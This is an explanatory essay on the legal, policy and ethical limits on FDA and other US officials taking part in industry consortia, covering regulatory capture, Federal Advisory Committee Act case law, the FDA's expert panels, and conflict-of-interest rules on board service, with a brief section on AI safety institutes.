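# Legal and ethical limits on a regulator's participation in industry consortia

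## What can go wrong when a regulator joins an industry consortium

A regulator is a public body that writes and enforces the rules for an industry. Some regulators also do scientific work with the companies they oversee, often to settle how everyone should test a certain kind of product. They tend to do this in a consortium, a standing group of organizations, including competing companies, that work together on a shared problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new medicine may be sold in the United States. Its *Scientific Public Private Partnerships and Consortia* lists more than sixty groups that include FDA drug scientists, on subjects ranging from Parkinson's disease to the stability of drugs in use.

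Consortium work is useful, but it also brings officials into regular private contact with people whose products their agency will later judge. American law, agency policy and professional ethics all limit what those officials may do in a consortium.

### Why the FDA wanted consortia

The FDA's *CDER Staff Participation in Public Private Partnerships and Consortia* (2017), a manual for the staff of its drug center, requires a consortium to include at least one nonprofit organization and at least one business. The center's staff can take part only if the convener, which sets up and runs the consortium, is a nonprofit outside the US government, so that neither the regulator nor a drug company is in charge.

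The manual limits the work to "precompetitive" research, whose results help all companies in a field and concern no single company's product. Developing a better test for early kidney damage in laboratory rats would qualify, but studying whether one company's painkiller damages kidneys would not. The distinction is less clear than the definition suggests, because a company whose drug does harm kidneys has more to lose from a better kidney test than its rivals do.

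The FDA began to press for joint research of this kind in 2004. Its report that year, *Innovation or Stagnation*, described an industry that was spending more on research but bringing fewer new medicines to the agency. A drug entering its first human trials had about an 8 percent chance of reaching the market, down from a historical rate of about 14 percent. Most of the tools for checking safety were decades old. One company estimated that it had lost more than $2 billion in ten years on drugs that turned out to damage the liver.

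Developing better tests required data that companies held separately. *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology*, an account of a European data-sharing project, describes how a group of industry safety scientists realized in 2008 that their companies together held the largest collection of unpublished, high-quality animal toxicity data. Companies did not routinely share this data because the research behind it was confidential. The FDA could see data from all the companies, including data from failed programs, but it could not publish the details of most failures. Company scientists knew their own products well but often lacked information about the rest of the field.

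A company could invent an excellent safety test and gain little from it unless the FDA accepted the results as evidence. When the agency did accept a new measure, the effect could be large. For HIV, the FDA brought together the holders of the data, analyzed it with industry and academic scientists, and agreed to approve drugs based on blood measurements such as the amount of virus. Some of those drugs went from first human use to market in three and a half years.

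A group of drug companies formed the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium in 2006. Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA joins forces with pharma companies to target safety issues* (2006) reported that the consortium's aim was to let the companies determine which of their own laboratory tests the FDA should recommend. This was a sensible scientific project and a good reason to involve the FDA, but it also meant that regulated companies were meeting to discuss what their regulator should say.

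### Four risks

One danger is that a consortium may advise the regulator out of public view. For example, ten drug companies could meet agency scientists in private every month and agree on how many patients a trial needs, and the agency could then publish that number as its own guidance. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) addresses this risk by setting openness rules for any outside group that an agency established or "utilized" to get advice.

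Divided loyalty can arise even in a consortium that does everything in public. An official might sit on the board of a nonprofit consortium and also help decide whether the agency will accept the consortium's new test, when a refusal would cost the nonprofit its largest grant. Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars officials from acting on matters in which they or an organization on whose board they sit has a financial interest.

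A consortium can also let companies buy access to officials or learn confidential information about competitors. For example, a company might pay $50,000 for a seat at a consortium's meetings and hear from an official over coffee that a rival's unapproved drug has injured patients. The Trade Secrets Act makes that disclosure a crime. FDA policy addresses the fee by requiring the convener to promise not to suggest that payment buys access to the agency or influence over it.

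Finally, a regulator may come to depend on the industry. An agency that gets most of its budget from five companies, and most of its recruits from their laboratories, may repeatedly find reasons to be lenient with them. Statutes on user fees, which regulated companies pay to fund the agency that reviews them, and ethics rules on gifts and job offers address the financial ties, but hardly any rules address the habits of mind that lead to leniency.

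These remedies can conflict. Open meetings protect the public from secret advice, but companies will not share confidential safety data in them. An agency that refuses all industry money may have too few scientists to check what industry scientists tell it. Designing a consortium largely means deciding which of these drawbacks to accept.

### Regulatory capture, by money and by outlook

Scholars have written most about dependence, which they call regulatory capture, where regulation shifts from serving the public interest to serving the regulated industry. The economist George Stigler made the boldest form of the claim in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation, which then works mainly for that industry's benefit. Unlike a company, the state can coerce, and he reasoned that an industry with enough political power will use that coercion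 to keep rivals out.

Stigler's main example was state weight limits on trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Across the states, Stigler found looser weight limits where the average rail haul was longer. Trucks competed less well on long hauls, so the railroads had less reason to oppose them.

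Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, accept that capture is real but think scholars diagnose it far too easily. Any regulation leaves somebody better off, so scholars who look for winners will always find one. Carpenter and Moss use the word only when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. To prove capture, a scholar must give an account of the public interest that someone could show to be wrong, show that policy shifted away from that interest, and show that the industry acted deliberately and strongly enough to explain a good part of the shift.

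In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission, because it would increasingly take the railroads' view as it grew older. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one observer with a stake in the outcome expected this to happen.

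Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less beneficial, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced entirely. Stigler had in mind capture that creates barriers to rivals, but in what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, industry gets weaker rules or enforcement. Members of a consortium on drug testing might persuade the regulator to adopt a safety test that is too easy to pass, or one so expensive that only large companies can afford it.

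Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard of proof will miss some real cases. That may be acceptable to a historian, but someone deciding in advance whether an official may join a board cannot wait for proof of intent. Conflict-of-interest rules therefore apply where bias is likely, whether or not anyone has shown it.

The legal scholar James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, distinguishes two ways an industry can gain this influence. The first, described by the traditional theory, is through material self-interest. An agency may need the companies' money, its officials may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry, or companies may support legislators who then pressure the agency. Kwak's harshest example is the Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US banking regulator, which seems to have courted fee-paying banks by promising lax supervision.

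The other route, which Kwak calls cultural capture, needs no payment. Officials come to see the world as the industry does because they trust people they regard as members of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and absorb the views of those they meet socially. Kwak describes a visit in 2010 by staff of a new consumer protection bureau to a large financial company. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. That person, who worked for the company's existing regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

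The evidence for this second route is suggestive and mostly indirect. Kwak draws on experiments such as one with trainee officers in the Swiss army, who trusted members of their own platoon more than others even though the army had assigned the platoons at random. Nobody has run such an experiment on drug reviewers. Kwak admits that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that officials chose a policy because they shared the industry's outlook, since they can always give a respectable reason for the same view. This second route also doesn't always fit Carpenter and Moss's definition, because an official may drift toward the industry's view without any company planning it.

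Still, it could easily happen in a consortium. The FDA expects a liaison, an employee assigned to advise a consortium, to attend the scheduled meetings and debate the science in detail with the other members, some of whom work for the companies. Rules can keep money out of that relationship, but preventing familiarity and respect would require ending the collaboration.

### Law, policy and ethics

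People in this field use the word "rules" for limits that are some much more binding than others. The important differences are who can change a limit and what happens to someone who breaks it.

Legal limits come from statutes and binding regulations, and an agency may waive them only where the law allows. An FDA employee who reveals the contents of a company's confidential application to a consortium violates the Trade Secrets Act and risks prosecution. Despite their name, the federal "ethics rules" on gifts, speaking fees, travel money and future employment are also legally binding on officials.

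An agency sets its own policy for its staff and can rewrite it. The FDA's drug center issued its manual on consortia in 2017 and recertified it in 2023. Under the manual, a liaison may explain regulatory standards and gaps in the science in general terms. The liaison may not discuss a particular company's application, predict what a review would conclude, or take part in the consortium's financial or legal decisions. A liaison also may not hold a fiduciary role, which carries a duty to look after the consortium's interests.

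The drug center chose to impose that last ban. The FDA lets an employee serve on an outside board as part of the job if superiors decide the service is in the agency's interest and the agency's lawyers confirm that the agency has the authority to make the assignment. The penalties are also very different. If a convener breaks its promises, the center's director may withdraw the FDA's staff. The manual binds only the drug center, and employees elsewhere in the FDA have to ask their managers how far similar principles apply to them.

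Ethical norms cover conduct that no specific rule forbids. The FDA expects employees who serve on outside boards to be "mindful" of the manual's principles, although the description of a liaison's duties does not strictly bind them. The manual sets no penalty for failing to be mindful. Such expectations depend on conscience, colleagues and the fear of embarrassment. These pressures can be strong in a scientific agency, but outsiders cannot easily enforce the expectations.

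Recusal, which means stepping aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest, can be required by law, required by the agency or voluntary. Section 208 can make it compulsory for an official with a financial stake. If a liaison would also have a significant part in reviewing an application that grew out of the consortium's work, the drug center decides case by case whether to require recusal, and whether the liaison should leave the review, the consortium or both. A scientist covered by neither rule might still step aside so that nobody has reason to doubt the result.

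### AI safety institutes

Governments now face these questions in artificial intelligence (AI) as well. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, and most such institutes have no power to license a model or keep one off the market. The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025, as Chris MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards.

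NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties. The center is to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and works with other NIST staff to help industry write voluntary standards. The list includes no power to approve or refuse a product, so a developer can't gain a license by winning the center's goodwill. But a developer can decline to sign an agreement, and a testing body that needs companies' consent has a reason to keep them content even if it never takes their money.

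## The FDA's outside expert panel and the law on advisory committees

In 1988 the FDA hired a private scientific body to advise it on food safety. A trade newsletter and two consumer groups sued to open the experts' meetings to the public. The case ended in *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that has issued most of the leading rulings on the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). The decision shows how independent of an agency a group of experts must be if the agency wants to hear their advice in private.

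### What FACA requires

Congress passed FACA in 1972 to reduce the number of committees, boards and councils advising the executive branch and to let the public know what the remaining ones did and cost. An advisory committee must file a charter, keep detailed minutes, give notice of its meetings and generally open them to the public. A federal official with the power to adjourn must attend each meeting. Anyone may inspect the committee's documents, within the limits of the Freedom of Information Act, and its membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view. The Federation of American Scientists' *How an Obscure Law Shapes the Way the Public Engages* puts the number of active committees at about 1,000.

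Most drug consortia could not work under these rules. Confidential data is a problem in open meetings, and a convener can't easily balance a membership that depends on which companies hold that data.

FACA covers "any committee, board, commission, council, conference, panel, task force, or other similar group", along with its subgroups, if a statute created it, if the President "established or utilized" it, or if an agency did so to obtain "advice or recommendations" for the government. Committees made up entirely of federal officers or employees are exempt.

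The word "utilized" in FACA is a problem because, in the everyday sense, an agency utilizes a group whenever it reads the group's report and changes its position as a result. Under that reading, FACA would cover trade associations, university seminars and every drug consortium whose papers an FDA reviewer has found helpful.

### The food safety panel

In March 1988 the FDA called for bids to provide expert counsel on the safety of food and cosmetics, without mentioning panels. Of the two bidders, only the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB), which linked seven societies of biomedical researchers, offered to assemble groups of experts. It won the contract in June. In September the FDA sent FASEB a task order requiring a panel to identify the main food safety issues of the coming decade. The panel would report to FASEB, which would review its work and prepare a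 report for the FDA. FASEB picked seven experts, who first met over three days in January 1989, with part of the meeting closed to the public.

The plaintiffs won at first. In *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1989), Judge Louis Oberdorfer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the FDA had both established and utilized the panel. It did not matter to him who first proposed it. The task order required a panel and left FASEB no other way to produce the advice, and FASEB had written to the members that it was setting up the panel at the FDA's request.

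Oberdorfer decided whether the FDA "utilized" the panel by looking at whose opinions would reach the agency. FASEB had assigned three people to the project: a director, an administrative assistant and a secretary. Its brochure advertised bookkeeping, a print shop and conference rooms, with no sign that it could supply scientific expertise. The panel had to approve the report before it went out, and the FDA would see a draft before any FASEB supervisor did. If FASEB's director found the report scientifically invalid and the panel refused to change it, FASEB could only withhold it and break the contract. It had no right to send the FDA its own views instead. Oberdorfer concluded that the FDA would get the panel's advice under FASEB's name.

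About three months later the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice*. Since 1952 the Justice Department had asked a committee of the American Bar Association, a private lawyers' organization, for its views on possible federal judges. The association chose the committee's 14 members, all of whom belonged to it. The advocacy group Public Citizen wanted the committee's records. It conceded that the government had not established the committee and argued only that the government utilized it.

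The justices declined to read "utilized" in one common sense of the word, though they agreed that the government had used the committee in that sense. They found considerable evidence that Congress had mainly wanted stricter compliance from committees that existing regulations already covered, and similar treatment for a small class of publicly funded groups. In their view, "utilized" extended FACA only slightly beyond groups the government forms. A private group falls under it only if its ties to an agency are so close that officials can strictly manage it.

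The FDA appealed, relying on that ruling, and the D.C. Circuit reversed in an opinion by Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. FASEB had proposed the panel and alone had selected its members. It set the agenda, scheduled the meetings, and would have reviewed the panel's work and issued the final report. FDA officials had no power to manage any of this. So FASEB had established the panel and was utilizing it.

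The two courts applied different tests to the same facts. Judge Oberdorfer considered whose advice the FDA would receive, while the appeals court considered who ran the panel. Since 1990, courts have decided most cases about privately run groups by looking at who runs the group, even when the agency pays for it and is the only audience for its report.

### Influence and control

In *Byrd v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1999), the D.C. Circuit considered how involved an agency can be with an outside panel before a court will find that the agency manages it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had drafted an update of its report on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, and paid a consulting firm to have experts review the draft. The agency gave the firm a list of 24 scientists, and the firm chose four panelists from the list and two from its own database. The EPA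 had the right to approve the final selection, wrote the panel's questions and could comment on the firm's draft report. An EPA employee opened the meeting by repeating the questions, and several others joined the discussion.

Daniel Byrd, a consulting toxicologist, attended the public meeting. He had asked three times for the notes the panelists wrote beforehand, and the agency had refused each time. It released them months later, after the panel had finished. Both sides agreed that if FACA applied, the panel had violated it.

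The court held, two to one, that FACA did not apply. The firm had chosen the members, managed the meeting and written the report. The majority wrote that even significant influence by an agency falls short of control. It judged the EPA by what the agency had actually done, and the EPA had never used its power to reject panelists. The majority said the result might have been different if it had.

Judge Stephen Williams dissented on this point, though he thought the case was close. He argued that a firm that knows its client can reject names will take that into account when it draws up the list, just as presidents consider senators' opinions when they nominate judges. I think Williams better describes how contractors behave, but the majority's rule stands, and it lets an agency keep a veto in the contract as long as it doesn't use it.

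The court relied on its own 1994 ruling, which matters even more for consortia. That case concerned an advisory group to the US Sentencing Commission on which the Justice Department had placed its own employees. Their presence gave the department influence over the group, but the court held that this influence was not control.

The D.C. Circuit's *In re Cheney* (2005) dealt with the reverse situation, in which private people take part in a government committee. In 2001 President George W. Bush set up a group under Vice President Dick Cheney to develop an energy policy and appointed only federal officials to it. The advocacy groups Judicial Watch and the Sierra Club alleged that energy executives had participated so fully that they were members in practice. If so, the group was no longer all-federal and lost its exemption. The plaintiffs relied on the same court's 1993 ruling on President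 Bill Clinton's health care task force, which had allowed for such "de facto" members.

The full court rejected the claim, holding that an outsider counts as a member of such a committee only if the President has given that person a vote or, where the committee works by consensus, a veto. The judges compared persuasive outsiders to the aides who accompany members of Congress to hearings, who may have great influence but are not members of the committee. They also relied on a statement that the group's staff had met outsiders only to collect individual views, without trying to reach a collective judgment.

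The court tied this test to committees in the Executive Office of the President, where applying FACA could interfere with the President's constitutional right to seek confidential advice. An ordinary agency like the FDA has a weaker claim to the exemption. A drug consortium couldn't use it anyway, because company scientists normally have a say in the consortium's decisions.

### One consortium, one change at a time

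Suppose twelve drug companies want a better blood test for early liver damage. A nonprofit invites them, raises the money, runs the meetings and publishes the resulting method in a journal. Two FDA scientists attend as liaisons, and the agency later reads the article. FACA almost certainly does not apply, because the FDA neither formed the group nor manages it. The answers below are predictions from the rulings, and no court has decided these exact facts.

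Whether the panel is an advisory committee depends partly on who chooses its members. If the FDA gives the convener a list of twenty suitable scientists and the convener uses some of them, the benzene case suggests that the panel is not an advisory committee. If the FDA strikes three names from the convener's list, the outcome is uncertain, because the EPA never did that. If the FDA picks everyone itself in order to get their advice, it has probably established an advisory committee, even if the convener books the rooms and pays the bills.

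Control of the agenda matters less. The FDA might write the group's questions, such as how large a rise in a certain protein should count as liver damage. The EPA did this in the benzene case and won, so setting the agenda would probably not be enough on its own to make FACA apply, although it would add weight to other signs of control.

If the convener chooses the members but an FDA scientist chairs the group, calls its meetings and decides when its report is finished, FACA probably applies even though the FDA did not found the group. This arrangement comes close to the strict management that the Supreme Court described. FACA requires an official with the power to adjourn meetings of real advisory committees, but in a private consortium, giving an FDA official that power, even as a precaution, would be evidence that the agency was in charge. A liaison who only attends and argues is much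 less likely to bring the group under FACA.

The convener's origins could also matter, because the D.C. Circuit has read "utilized" to include management by a semiprivate body that the government helped create. If Congress had set up the convener as a foundation to support the FDA, the convener's control of the group might count against the agency.

If the consortium is otherwise private, the law on advisory committees probably does not apply, even if the members vote to recommend that the FDA accept the new test and the convener sends the agency their recommendation in a letter. The law did not cover the food safety panel, even though that panel existed to advise the FDA.

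The intended audience for a group's advice matters more when the agency has formed the group itself. The D.C. Circuit's *Sofamor Danek Group v. Gaus* (1995) concerned a 23-member panel that a federal health research agency had set up to write a guideline on treating lower back pain. A maker of devices for back surgery argued that the panel was really advising Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, on what to pay for. The court disagreed, because Congress had said that the guidelines were for doctors and other practitioners. The government could consult the guideline later without making the panel an advisory committee.

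An FDA-founded consortium that wrote a laboratory method for companies could make the same argument, but with less confidence. The judges relied on Congress's statement of purpose and warned that an agency's description of its committee might be suspect, since agencies have a motive to avoid FACA.

### What the rulings reward

Under these rulings, an agency that wants private discussions with industry does best to let someone else found the consortium, choose its members, run it and sign its reports. The agency can still send scientists, suggest members and ask questions. The drug center's manual on consortia describes an arrangement much like this, and the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, which has FDA scientists as advisers, is broadly similar.

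Keeping FDA staff away from a consortium's money also reduces conflicts of interest, and the agency could have adopted the manual's rules for that reason alone, so the resemblance does not show that FACA produced the design. The Federation of American Scientists reports complaints that FACA's administrative burdens lead some agencies to give up processes that might trigger the law. These complaints make it plausible that agency lawyers think about FACA when they review a consortium, but they do not show that lawyers did so in any particular case.

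The incentive can discourage an agency from pushing for balanced membership. Suppose the convener of the liver consortium invites only large companies and no patient groups. An FDA official who insists on a broader membership is doing what FACA would require of an advisory committee, but is also moving the agency closer to having chosen the members. The safest course legally is to suggest a broader membership and accept the convener's decision. An agency that founds and runs a consortium itself, as NIST does for AI, loses this protection and needs another reason why FACA does not apply, for example that the group does not give the government collective advice.

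### Is the line a loophole?

Critics can fairly say that these rulings let an agency use a contractor to get a panel it may not set up itself. In the benzene case, the EPA decided it wanted a panel, suggested most of the members, wrote the questions and paid for the work. The public got less than FACA would have given it because the EPA worked through a consulting firm. The EPA's lawyer conceded in court that contractors might hold such meetings again without following FACA.

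The D.C. Circuit partly answered this objection in the food safety case. The court noted that Congress knew government contractors face rules of their own, including procurement regulations that require agencies to identify and resolve conflicts of interest that could impair a contractor's objectivity. The committee report on the final bill also said that FACA would not apply to organizations with contracts with federal agencies. A line based on control is also defensible on practical grounds, because Congress did not mean to regulate every consultation between an agency and a group with opinions, and officials can at least check control in advance.

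The argument from procurement rules is reasonable for FASEB but much weaker for a drug consortium. A consortium funded by company fees may have no federal contract, in which case the procurement rules don't apply to it. Even where they apply, they don't require open meetings or the presence of a consumer advocate. FACA committees must also be free of inappropriate influence by "any special interest", as the D.C. Circuit noted in the Cheney case, and a consortium of drug companies could hardly guarantee that. The main limit on the FDA's part in such a consortium is the agency's own policy.

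### The FDA's own expert panels

Since May 2025 the FDA has convened its own panels of outside experts. It lists five for 2025, on talc, infant formula, hormone treatment for menopause, antidepressants in pregnancy and testosterone for men, and another for February 2026. The agency invites the public to attend and livestreams the sessions. According to *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*, a critique by the advocacy group Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund, the FDA selects about 8 to 12 experts for a two-hour meeting, and each speaks for a few minutes.

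The FDA chooses the panelists and the subject and hosts the event, so nobody can say that a contractor ran the group. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) reports that officials nevertheless said the panels differ from advisory committees and are not subject to FACA.

C. Joseph Ross Daval and Aaron Kesselheim, who study drug regulation at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard Medical School, argue that the panels may well be unlawful. Craven (2026) sets out their case in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*. The difficulty for their case is the 1993 ruling on the Clinton task force, in which the court said that FACA covers a committee asked for advice "as a group, and not as a collection of individuals". At the menopause panel in July 2025, the speakers presented one after another, and the FDA did not ask them to deliberate together or make joint recommendations.

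Daval and Kesselheim think that the FDA is deliberately exploiting this distinction. The agency's description of the panels says that "individual experts may offer their recommendations for regulatory action", and they suspect that the agency wrote this with FACA in mind. They also say that many speakers seemed handpicked for views that the agency already favored. In November 2025 the FDA announced that it was removing the strongest warnings from hormone treatments for menopause, and its commissioner, Marty Makary, said that the change was "based on" the panel. They argue that a court might decide that the agency wanted the authority of an advisory committee without the risk of unpredictable advice.

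Makary's own words support the critics' case. Science News' *U.S. FDA may nix black box warning on some menopause estrogen treatments* reports that he opened the menopause panel by asking the experts to "help guide us" on what the FDA should do. He defends the format by saying that committees under FACA are bureaucratic, according to *FDA To Proceed With ‘Expert Panels’ Amid HRT Conflict Concerns* (Zarzecki, 2025). Health researchers told Zarzecki that almost all the members of the menopause panel stood to gain financially if the FDA removed the warning.

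Anyone can watch these panels, so the main problem is the loss of FACA's other protections and the checks on members' interests that go with them. FACA requires 15 days' notice of a meeting, but the FDA has announced some panels only days ahead, as a food and drug lawyer points out in the Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund's *FDA ‘Expert Panels’ Raise Concerns of Evading Regulations, Ethics*. Members of the FDA's formal advisory committees disclose their financial interests before each meeting. GAO found 15 recusals across 17 meetings about opioids between 2018 and 2025, each with about 29 invited members. Daval and Kesselheim say the FDA does no such screening for the expert panels.

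### The Climate Working Group

A case from another department shows how a judge may treat a group that officials picked themselves. In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright invited five scientists to form a Climate Working Group. Its report questioned mainstream climate science, and the EPA cited it when proposing to repeal the finding that underlies US limits on greenhouse gases. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued that August.

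In *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* (2025), Judge William Young of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts rejected the government's defense, which relied on an exemption for groups that officials assemble to "exchange facts or information". He explained that the exemption suits loose gatherings, such as a 1970s White House program that brought in entirely new people every two weeks. Wright's group had a fixed membership and wrote a report urging a particular approach to climate policy. Young wrote that it "borders on sophistry" to call that a mere review of the literature.

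The five scientists had agreed to take part only if no official edited their work, and they said that the department kept its promise. This didn't exempt the group from FACA, because the Secretary had invited its members himself, and an agency that forms a group to get its advice can't avoid the law by leaving the group alone afterwards. The scientists' independence would have been strong evidence for the government if the dispute had been about whether the department managed the group. In January 2026 Young entered a judgment declaring that the group was an advisory committee.

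The ruling could be used both for and against the FDA's expert panels. Young relied on an earlier case in which the court found that a committee was giving advice even though the agency had told it to make no recommendations, so a carefully worded sentence on the FDA's website may not protect the agency much. But the climate scientists wrote a joint report, while the FDA's panelists have spoken one at a time. Young's decision also doesn't bind judges in Washington, who would have to start from the 1993 ruling. The FDA's position is defensible under that precedent, but it becomes harder to maintain that there was no group each time an official credits "the panel" with a decision.

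The plaintiffs won the climate case but got less than they had asked for. Young refused an emergency order in September because the plaintiffs could challenge the EPA's final decision later. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* reports that in his final judgment he found the government had repaired the harm by disclosing the group's records, and dismissed the EPA from the case. The report stayed on government websites, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026).

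Genevieve Kanter, a health policy scholar at the University of Southern California, expects even less from a suit over the FDA's panels. She told Craven that people who follow the agency generally think the panels are unlawful, but that hardly anyone has enough to gain from suing. A successful plaintiff might force the FDA to screen its experts and publish more documents. Kanter calls these small procedural victories and doubts they would stop the agency from using panels to justify policies it has already chosen.

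## The ban on officials joining outside boards, and its relaxation in 2013

The court rulings on advisory committees do not bar an FDA official from holding one of twenty seats on a consortium's board, because an official with one seat does not manage the consortium. From 1996 to 2013, however, the criminal conflict-of-interest law, Section 208 (18 U.S.C. 208), mostly prevented officials from holding such seats. Section 208 applies when an official knows of a financial interest in a government matter and the matter would affect that interest directly and predictably.

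Section 208 counts the financial interests of certain others as an official's own, including those of a spouse and of any organization in which the official serves as "officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee". Lawyers call these imputed interests. An organization's interests count even if it pays the official nothing.

### The 1996 opinion on FBI staff

In 1996 the FBI's general counsel asked the Justice Department whether bureau staff could sit on the boards of private nonprofits as part of their jobs. Several agencies had long assigned employees to the boards of professional associations and scientific societies, and they did not think Section 208 barred the practice. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Service on the Board of Directors of Non-Federal Entities* (1996), dated November 19, concluded that it did. That office interprets the law for the whole executive branch, so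 its answer affected every agency.

The reasoning starts from state law, under which a director usually owes fiduciary duties to the organization and must act in its interest. But a federal employee owes loyalty to the United States, whose interests may differ from the organization's. In 1994 the same office had said that an official who was also a director of an outside organization could not, in her government job, work on a matter that affected the organization's finances.

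The 1996 opinion extended this to board service. If an agency assigns an employee to a nonprofit's board, her work there is also government work. Section 208 forbids her to vote on the nonprofit's budget, because the vote would be an official action affecting the finances of an organization whose interests the law treats as hers.

Suppose the FDA had assigned a chemist to the board of a nonprofit that runs a consortium on liver tests, and the board voted to raise the annual membership fee from $20,000 to $25,000. Under the opinion, her vote would have broken the law even if she gained nothing and the FDA welcomed the increase. Recusal would not have helped much, because so many board decisions involve money.

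The opinion left three ways for an official to serve on an outside board in an official capacity. Congress could authorize the service by statute, and the official would then owe a duty only to the United States. The organization could release the official from fiduciary duties, if state law allowed it. Or the agency could grant a waiver after finding that the interest was too small to be likely to affect the official's integrity. An employee could also join a board privately, in her own time, but she then had to stay out of government matters that affected the organization's finances.

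Even at its strictest, this ban did not cover much of what worries people about industry consortia. It counted the nonprofit's finances as the official's own, but not the finances of the nonprofit's members. A company in the liver consortium might stand to make a billion dollars from an FDA decision, but its profits did not count as the chemist's because she was not a director of that company.

### Boards that write technical standards

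The ban soon caused difficulty with standards organizations. Private bodies write many of the technical standards that American industry uses, and in 1995 Congress told federal agencies to use such standards where they could. The same law directs agencies to consult these bodies, and to take part in developing the standards when doing so serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. An employee could hardly take part fully if Section 208 kept her off the board that adopted the standards.

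The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 208 to Service by Executive Branch Employees* (August 24, 1998) treated the 1995 law as the statutory permission that the earlier opinion required. Congress had not mentioned boards, but the office inferred the permission from Congress's instruction to participate. Employees may therefore sit on a private standards body's board as part of their jobs, to the extent that they need the seat to take part in setting standards.

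The permission does not cover boards that handle only administration and have no direct part in setting standards. Section 208 still applies to an employee who serves on such a board, unless the employee has a waiver or a release. According to the opinion, chairing a working committee or subcommittee does not trigger Section 208, as long as the position carries no fiduciary duty and does not make the official an employee of the organization. The office also doubted that a position missing from the statute's list could cause imputation at all.

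The opinion matters for NIST because the agency works mainly on standards. A NIST engineer could join the board of a standards body that votes on methods for testing AI models. If the board only hired staff and paid the rent while technical committees wrote the methods, the 1998 opinion would not cover her seat, but she could still chair one of the committees. The case for joining the board of a research consortium that publishes a useful method is weaker, since the 1995 law refers to "voluntary consensus standards bodies" and a consortium does not become one just by writing a method that others adopt.

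### Why the ethics office relaxed the rule

The Office of Government Ethics, which writes conflict-of-interest regulations for the executive branch, heard complaints about the 1996 opinion for years and recounts them in *Government Employees Serving in Official Capacity in Nonprofit Organizations* (2013). Some agencies granted waivers and others refused, often for the same organization, and many of those that refused were uneasy about waiving a criminal statute. Employees who instead joined boards in a private capacity were unsure whether they could mention their jobs or use office time.

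In 2006 the ethics office asked Congress to change Section 208, but Congress did not act. In 2010 John Berry, who ran the government's personnel office, wrote that the restrictions cut federal scientists off from their fields. He thought they most affected researchers whose promotion depended partly on their standing among other scientists.

Section 208 lets the ethics office exempt financial interests that are too remote or inconsequential to affect an official's work. The office used that power in March 2013, and the exemption, 5 CFR 2640.203(m), took effect on April 5. It allows an employee to take part in any matter where the only obstacle is the financial interest of a nonprofit that she serves "solely in an official capacity, as an officer, director or trustee".

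The ethics office thought the conflict that the Justice Department had identified "may be more theoretical than real". An employee's agency decides whether she joins a board, and can later tell her to do less or to resign from the board. Agencies generally approve service only with organizations whose interests match their own. Ethics officials had also struggled to explain to employees why they needed a waiver for an assignment that their own agency had judged proper.

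Any nonprofit can qualify for the exemption. One member of the public wanted the government to publish a list of approved organizations, but the office replied that no single list could suit so many agencies. An organization that supported the exemption asked that agencies at least post the names of employees on outside boards, because some nonprofits were "dominated by corporate members". The office refused this too, saying that employees had to be able to rely on the exemption without waiting for their agency to act first, though an agency could publish the names if it wished.

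The 2013 exemption treats a nonprofit whose members are all regulated by the employee's agency the same as a scientific society. It does not cover for-profit companies. Most of the 64 comments on the proposal came from nonprofit associations, and the office's examples were professional associations, scientific societies and groups that promote health information. The office seems to have had such groups mainly in mind, but the text also covers industry consortia.

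The exemption also covers the employee's work at her own agency. Before 2013, Section 208 would have stopped an FDA employee on a consortium's board from helping the FDA decide on a grant to the consortium, or on a new test whose rejection would cost the consortium money. Section 208 no longer stops her from helping with such decisions if the FDA assigned her to the board and she has no other stake. Some agencies used to grant waivers only if the employee stayed out of decisions on grants and contracts for the organization. They may still impose that condition, but the exemption does not require it.

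### The rules that still apply

The exemption removes one kind of imputed interest. If an FDA official on a consortium's board or her husband owns shares in a member company, Section 208 still applies to those shares. It also applies once she starts negotiating for a paid job with the consortium or one of its members, since she would not hold that job on the government's behalf. After she leaves the government, separate rules limit how she may lobby her old agency.

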